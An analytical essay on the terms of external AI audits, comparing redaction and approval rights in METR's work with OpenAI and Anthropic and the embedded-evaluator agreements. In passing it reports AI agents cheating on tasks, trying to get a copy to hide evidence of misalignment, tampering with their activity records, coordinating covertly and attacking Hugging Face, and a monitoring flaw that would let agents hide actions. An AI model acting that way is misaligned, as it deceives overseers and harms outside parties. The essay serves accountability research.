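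Pooled funding would probably help less with AI audits than it did in Gujarat, because AI auditors depend on developers for access as well as money. They would still depend on developers for access unless someone else decided which auditor gets access to the next model.

Random rechecks are also weaker when an auditor does few audits. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 factories a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the team would have only a 4% chance of avoiding rechecks altogether. At the same rate, an AI auditor that examines three models a year would have a 51% chance. To bring that down to 4%, the checkers would have to recheck about two-thirds of its audits. They may as well recheck all of them, at least for the most dangerous capabilities.

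A recheck of an AI audit is also harder to interpret. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest teams can get quite different results from the same model because they prompt it differently or give it different amounts of computing time. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could therefore discourage auditors from trying unusual methods, which may be the ones that find new problems. It would be safer to have the second team check whether the first followed its protocol and whether its records support its conclusions. AI audits are easier to recheck in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

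Secrecy rules out some of these methods but not all. The COMPare team could do its work only because the plans and papers were public. In Gujarat, the auditors sent their reports to the factory and the regulator, and pollution still fell. So an audit of something like biological weapons risk could affect a developer's behaviour without full publication, though customers would learn less. A regulator would have to receive the whole report and be willing to act on it, and a second team would have to be able to see the evidence.

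Registration could still work for tests that change quickly. The COMPare team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed the change, so a registry for AI audits could accept the kind of published record of changes suggested earlier.

There are few AI audits, so checking them all against their registered plans would take little time. At seven hours each, the slowest rate in the COMPare project, one person could check forty in about seven weeks. AI audits might take longer to check because their methods are less standardised, but the checking would still take little work compared with the audits themselves.

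Someone would also have to act on what the checker found. By 2019, the maximum US fine for reporting trial results late had risen to $12,103 a day, or about $4.4 million a year. A large AI developer could easily afford that, and given the FDA's enforcement record, it might never have to pay. A modest automatic penalty would probably be a better deterrent than a large one that a reluctant regulator has to impose.

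## What have AI developers let auditors publish so far?

AI developers have been more willing to let auditors publish their own conclusions than the evidence behind them. In November 2026 Anthropic let METR publish its own view of how fast the company's research was speeding up, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Earlier agreements often gave METR less freedom, and none promised that everything would be published. Most details of these agreements come from METR, which usually describes the terms in the report they apply to.

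### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

METR tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and published its report on August 7. In a note on independence, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed this approval. So OpenAI's approval right came with better access, and METR had published earlier reports on other OpenAI models without it.

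Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the redactions in reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong. METR had taken out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on August 1. He said the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public post that METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

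Sato's list is more specific than most redaction statements because it names the kinds of material removed. But readers had to find it in a comment thread, and they can't tell from it whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher report.

### Reviewing what Anthropic took out

Two months later, Anthropic wrote its own risk report and METR published a review of it. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave METR drafts with and without redactions, and answered follow-up questions with more non-public evidence. METR judged that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version accurately showed where they were.

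This helps readers because they mostly want to know whether the missing text would change their minds, and METR, which had read both versions, could tell them. Readers still had to trust METR on that point, but they could read the rest of Anthropic's argument themselves.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It thought Anthropic had been imprecise about which tasks were too complex for Opus 4 to do while hiding its reasoning, and perhaps overconfident about how reliably monitoring would catch misbehaviour. It also thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, though it still agreed that the risk was low. Both documents went through several revisions during the exchange, which probably fixed mistakes but also meant that readers saw only the disagreements that remained.

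METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read the unredacted text, and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR was more critical two months later in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and METR wrote that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

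In November, METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August risk report after reading both the public version and a private one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This finding is more useful to readers than a verdict that redactions were justified, because they learn in which direction to adjust the public report's account.

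These reviews are good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate public criticism from an auditor it works with. They are weaker evidence of commitment, because a company that accepts one bad review hasn't promised to accept later ones.

### The four-company pilot

In a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment" and keep it going despite the company's security and monitoring. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Because the pilot covered companies rather than particular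 models, its timetable wasn't tied to a product launch.

According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that they had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

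METR calls the loss of the approval right a meaningful improvement, and it was. But each company could still leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the first of its non-public facts for the report. By METR's account, the companies received their private reports before that point. So a company could learn much of what METR had found and thought of it before deciding whether to stay, though it gave up control before seeing the public report.

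If a company had left, the public report would have covered fewer companies. METR lists Amazon among the companies it has piloted risk assessments with, and says xAI has given it access and free tokens, but neither was part of this report. METR may never have invited them, or they may have said no at the start. Readers can't tell, much like the investors in Dye's model, who don't know whether a silent manager has any news.

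Readers can't tell whether a company missing from the report withdrew or was never invited. As a rough calculation, suppose a company had an even chance of being invited, every invited company joined, and one in five left after reading its private report. The chance that a missing company had left is then 0.1/0.6, or one in six. That is too low to justify an accusation, but it still casts unfair suspicion on a company that METR never invited. Publishing a list of participants in February would have removed that suspicion.

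The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything further that was important to METR's conclusions. However, METR says that the companies did remove a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. It didn't mention these individually because it didn't consider them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it describes as subjective. Readers could therefore tell from the statement that METR thought its conclusions still held, but not how much of the support for them had been removed.

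If METR must anonymise a finding and can say only that one of four companies had a particular weakness, customers of all four have some reason to worry, and the company with the weakness bears only part of the consequences.

METR says it accepted these terms because its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

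Brundage and colleagues had inferred this kind of pressure from auditors' incentives, and here an auditor confirmed it from its own experience. The missing comparisons are probably a greater loss than the omitted claims. Any careful editor cuts claims that are weak and beside the point, and this distorts a report only if equally weak flattering claims stay in. But a ministry choosing between four suppliers would want to know which monitors its agents best, and METR was one of very few outsiders that could have had an informed opinion.

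METR stands by its conclusions but says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. One reader commented on the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The public report came out in May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. METR had concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected the risk to get substantially worse within months, so its conclusion was probably already somewhat too reassuring by publication.

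### Approval again in June

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on structuring and negotiating the pilot agreements. But the agreements didn't change the terms on which METR tested individual models. Before METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to review and approve the post.

In that report, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and wouldn't judge conclusions about safety. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that was now public. But the contract gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to rely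 on the evaluation as robust oversight.

OpenAI approved METR's publication of some awkward findings about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR also published three estimates of the model's time horizon: about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of them robust.

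The informal understanding seems to have held in June, but it wasn't tested very hard, because METR's main conclusion was acceptable to OpenAI. METR found that the model didn't reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. If OpenAI ever blocked a worse conclusion, there would be no public report of it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff members and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

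OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that June 26 was the first time a model had gained administrator access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the agents later used as a message board. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. The investigators' own analysis supported the end date, but checking whether a model had gained this access before June 26 was out of scope.

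These dates left out two things that OpenAI had itself described at a security conference. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. Excluding these events prevented outsiders from checking OpenAI's account of them, though it didn't hide them. Both events bear more directly on how well OpenAI controls its agents than the attack on Hugging Face does.

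The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six of them closely resemble items on a list of questions for such investigations that METR had published the day before. These six included which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a fair question, since many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks, but it was also the one most likely to have an answer that OpenAI would welcome.

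The investigators didn't examine three subjects from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans for fixing the problem. Readers could therefore learn very little about whether OpenAI should have prevented the incident, despite the great deal of information about what the agents did in one week of July.

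The original plan allowed two days on site. During its first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In its early drafts, METR pointed out the limits of this data, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for two days each time. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used the main message board.

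The extra time changed the findings. METR's team first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept coming up in the agents' messages, was a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. OpenAI deserves credit for the four extra days and the additional data, but the agreement hadn't required either. Without them, METR would have had about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually got.

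OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Nearly everything the team discovered was non-public, including its conclusions, so on its face the agreement would have let OpenAI remove most of the findings.

OpenAI used this power fairly lightly. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased other passages in curly brackets, so readers can tell its words from the agents'. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. The main findings stayed in the public version. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many looked for ways to tamper with the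 records of their own activity.

OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and METR made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. In June, METR had told readers that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its tone. A redaction statement doesn't cover such edits, because moving an alarming finding from the first page to the tenth, for example, doesn't remove any text. METR disclosed that it had made these edits, but readers don't know what they were.

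METR also wrote that it knew while drafting that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. It said this had influenced its judgment calls, though it stood by its substantive claims. METR's concern here was what the public would learn from future investigations, rather than losing access to the next model. That is a respectable reason to be gentle, but it makes the present report harder to take at face value.

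OpenAI published its own account of the incident, informed in part by the investigation. METR didn't see this account beforehand, and the agreement didn't cover checking its claims. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and a law requiring companies to provide it after severe incidents if they won't do so voluntarily. METR, however, said that the investigation set an excellent precedent.

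METR later published its own report on another exercise at OpenAI, which lasted three weeks and involved a Redwood Research employee. METR's *Updates* dates the report to October 22, 2026.

### Free conclusions and missing evidence

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

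METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that share (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of its review of Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The scope of the interviews was fixed beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic considered relevant information too sensitive to share with METR. METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from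 which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, includes the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, a freedom that it hadn't had by right at OpenAI in June.

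METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said the table and other notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The comparison below, drawn from the published summary and coverage of the report, shows how much less the public saw than METR did.

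| Subject | What METR could examine | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers | A growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Causes of the speedup | Data on training compute, algorithms, and which staff contributed what | METR's estimate of AI's share, and its confidence that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause |
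| Obstacles to further speedup | Detailed information that changed METR's view several times | METR's conclusion that it saw no significant obstacle in the next 12 months, with the analysis redacted |
| Experience of staff | About 15 interviews and surveys by team | A summary, and some informal poll results |
| METR's own access | A detailed list of the data | A shortened list |

The redactions matter most for the third of these subjects. METR changed its mind about the obstacles more than once as it learned more, and it said it wasn't confident in its final view. Another expert with the same evidence might well have disagreed, but outsiders can see only METR's conclusion. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. It concluded that the public had to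 rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

The published evidence can also mislead. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. The public version includes this estimate but omits most of the evidence METR relied on, so readers trying to form an independent view have to work largely from the material METR considered weakest.

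There are still reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously. Anthropic couldn't change it, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't reading their own expectations into ambiguous data. But METR's freedom to state its conclusion doesn't replace evidence for it. In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, a firm promise similarly didn't make up for messages that couldn't be checked.

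Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day of publication in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the tradeoff. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

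The second reason is the better one, because the public would bear the harm. If a few changes in method explain most of the speedup, a detailed description could help every rival copy them. The argument is much weaker for figures on the size of the speedup, from which a rival could learn that it is behind but not how to catch up. Yet KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the speedup. Since McCandlish gave both reasons for the redactions as a whole, outsiders can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's lead.

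Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It's unclear how this affected Anthropic's incentives, since reports of faster progress might please investors but alarm regulators. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He suggested that Congress ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then check whether the public version is fair without revealing the details to Anthropic's competitors.

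### The terms side by side

The table compares the six engagements. A dash means that METR's published accounts, as described above, don't settle the point.

| Engagement | Company's approval | Exit | Redaction | Disclosing redactions | Scope and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI, August 2025 | Required | – | Details of a checklist, reasoning and an interim report | A METR staff member listed them on a forum | One model; published 6 days after the interim report |
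| Sabotage report, Anthropic, October 2025 | – | – | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR read both versions | METR judged the redactions in public | Sabotage risk from two models |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | None over the public report | Silent, until a company approved its first fact | Any non-public information about the company | Only if METR thought them highly relevant | Internal agents; one month; published about 9 weeks later |
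| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI, June 2026 | Required, with a legal right to block some conclusions | – | Informally limited to confidential material | METR disclosed the terms and said its conclusions hadn't changed | One model, mainly its capabilities |
| Hugging Face incident, OpenAI, August 2026 | No separate right described, but OpenAI could redact non-public findings | – | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI | Seven questions; 6 days on site; published 10 days later |
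| Research speed, Anthropic, November 2026 | None over the overall conclusions | – | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | About 11 weeks; published 7 days later |

METR's freedom to publish depended more on the kind of work than on the date. OpenAI gave up its right to approve an industry report covering four companies, but kept that right a few months later for a report on its own new model. This isn't surprising, since a developer has more at stake in a report on one product at launch, but customers are also most likely to use those reports.

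METR made the most progress on disclosing redactions. By November it had an explicit right to tell readers that its findings depended on missing evidence, and it did so prominently. This disclosure makes interference visible, which preserved much of the report's value in the earlier hospital example. It helps less when most of the important evidence is missing, because readers know to be cautious but have little basis for reaching a different conclusion from METR's.

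These agreements are probably better than average, because an auditor whose contract forbids it to describe the terms can't appear in such a table. Confidential contracts are the norm, as Brundage and colleagues found in their January 2026 survey, and developers usually write up the results themselves. Two developers can therefore both report "external testing" even if one let its auditor publish a critical review and the other paraphrased a private memo in a sentence.

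METR's coverage of developers is uneven. It lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. It made 12 of these in partnership with a developer, and all 12 concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its partnership with Google and Meta has contributed to one public report, in which METR took care not to invite comparisons between the companies.

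## What terms do auditors working inside the companies have?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside auditors, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. By mid-November both companies had agreed terms with some evaluators. Anthropic had kept most of its promise, but only to METR. OpenAI had given up a good deal of control over its auditors' conclusions but still decided what they could examine.

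### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to offer evaluators access, in a September 12 essay calling on the industry to slow down. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes his offer of "permanent, employee-level access", which would let evaluators check whether Anthropic was following its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. This meant desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

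Amodei's reason was selective disclosure. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. He called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that OpenAI would do the same (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*, 2026).

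The companies also made promises about publication. According to Reuters, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing and developers should be able to protect sensitive information. These conditions could matter more than the promise, because an auditor with complete editorial independence may still be limited to a very narrow question.

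Nobody could enforce any of this. But the promises were public and dated, so outsiders could compare them with whatever the companies later signed.

### The October negotiations

As recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the private talks to Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, one person said.

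The companies worried that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable in a field with only a few hundred specialists, but a strict ban would also prevent an auditor from comparing companies, which customers choosing between them would want. METR later reached agreements with both companies, so its terms evidently don't bar a whole organisation from working with both, though they might bar individuals.

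Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

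Reuters also saw a contract under which a company can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a developer with this clause can refuse consent for almost any fact in the evaluator's report and hardly needs a right to approve the text.

OpenAI's description of its standard practice also doesn't match an exercise from that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact.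 The researchers couldn't independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more transparency in future work.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15, the same week Reuters published its story on the talks. The change Reuters' source noticed came before the story appeared, so bad publicity can't fully explain it.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval,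 but Anthropic can require redactions in some areas, which CNA says include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

METR may also publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. In its earlier reports, METR stated whether the redacted material mattered. Now it can also say that Anthropic was wrong to remove it. Readers can't settle such a dispute themselves, but a self-serving redaction becomes more embarrassing for the company.

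The team also has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Few people would object to the first two restrictions, but architecture could matter to a risk assessment, for example if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only auditor in the top one. Auditors in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

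Starting a new auditor with less access is sensible, but requiring it to get permission to publish is harder to justify, since redaction already protects the secrets. The arrangement also gives an auditor a reason to be gentle in its first report, because Anthropic will decide whether to promote it after reading that report.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. A bank examiner answers to the regulator, whereas METR's access depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. One co-author of METR's November report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require a researcher in that position to step aside. It said none of its employees had equity in Anthropic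 at the time, but it had acknowledged in May that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Six people who share an office with the staff they assess will probably form more of these ties.

The heavy redactions in that November report were made under different terms, so they don't show how the embedded terms work. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic told METR that it used its broader redaction right in that project to remove material that could speed up other developers. The published grounds for redacting the embedded team's work don't mention that reason, although some of the same material might count as architecture. If the published list of grounds is nearly complete, METR could have kept much more of its evidence in the report under the embedded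 terms.

The difference would be in the evidence, since METR could already publish unwelcome conclusions. On the same day as the redacted report, it released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also under the broad redaction right. In the review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

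### Faculty and the evaluators' letter

In September, before it named METR, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture were already commercial partners through a deal announced in December 2025, which includes a joint business group. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

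On September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of auditing organisations published an open letter on arrangements like this, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fail this condition because of its joint business group. It would not fail because of the direct payment alone, since the signatories objected only to payment or rewards that depend on the findings.

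The joint business is probably the bigger problem. An auditor that loses a client over a harsh report normally loses the audit fee. Accenture could also damage a partnership unrelated to auditing, and its managers would notice that risk without any threat from Anthropic. The credit-rating study described earlier suggests the same problem.

This doesn't show that Faculty will hold back. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But when Anthropic named Faculty in September, it said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. In mid-October, according to Reuters, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and gave them less access and less freedom to publish.

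The signatories asked for a good deal more. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive an unflattering report. Redaction would have a time limit, and could protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. (Intellectual property is a broad exception. A developer could use it to defend many of the redactions in METR's November report.)

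People from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, an AI research lab, were among those who signed the letter, all in a personal capacity. All three organisations have since accepted terms from at least one developer that fall short of those in the letter. They probably preferred partial access to none, which is reasonable, but their acceptance suggests that developers still have most of the bargaining power.

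### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at greater length.

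| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
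| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internal workings | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

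Apollo has published the clearest rules on reporting. It will write two reports, one on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, and another on evaluations, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable. Each will cover methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. Apollo and the company also agreed beforehand which claims Apollo will examine, such as the claim that strong tests don't bring out subversion, so neither can quietly change them after seeing the results.

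OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. This improves on METR's June contract, which let OpenAI block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive. Nearly all unfavourable evidence from inside the company will also be confidential, so OpenAI will usually have a permitted reason to ask for its removal. Apollo also has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which is probably worth more than the limit on OpenAI's motives.

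Even so, readers may have to take the conclusions on trust. In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued that outside researchers should be able to read the evidence and form their own view (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). One reason Cotra gave is that they otherwise can't tell a competent auditor from an overly friendly one. This matters more when the developer chooses its auditors, as both companies do.

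If the work started when OpenAI announced it, Transluce's six weeks will end around New Year and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. Outsiders may therefore have to wait some time to see how OpenAI handles an unwelcome finding.

### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation, confirming the statement as a company, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in August, Apollo would need either OpenAI's attestation or its own evidence, perhaps from system records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

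Such a rule makes sense because the engineer may have misremembered, and an official confirmation is stronger evidence than a remark over lunch. Apollo can also use the remark as a lead.

But a refusal is hard to interpret. Apollo might, for example, ask OpenAI to confirm ten statements, of which six are true and harmless, two are mistaken, and two are true and damaging. If OpenAI confirms all but the mistaken statements, Apollo reports two refusals. If OpenAI also refuses to confirm the damaging ones, Apollo reports four. Readers don't know how many statements were mistaken, so they can't tell which policy OpenAI followed. They would learn more if OpenAI had to say whether it refused because a statement was wrong or because it was confidential.

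WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried engineer therefore can't talk to Apollo in private without OpenAI's prior approval. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

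### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics say that OpenAI hasn't delivered the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had named such checks as one of the main purposes of embedding evaluators.

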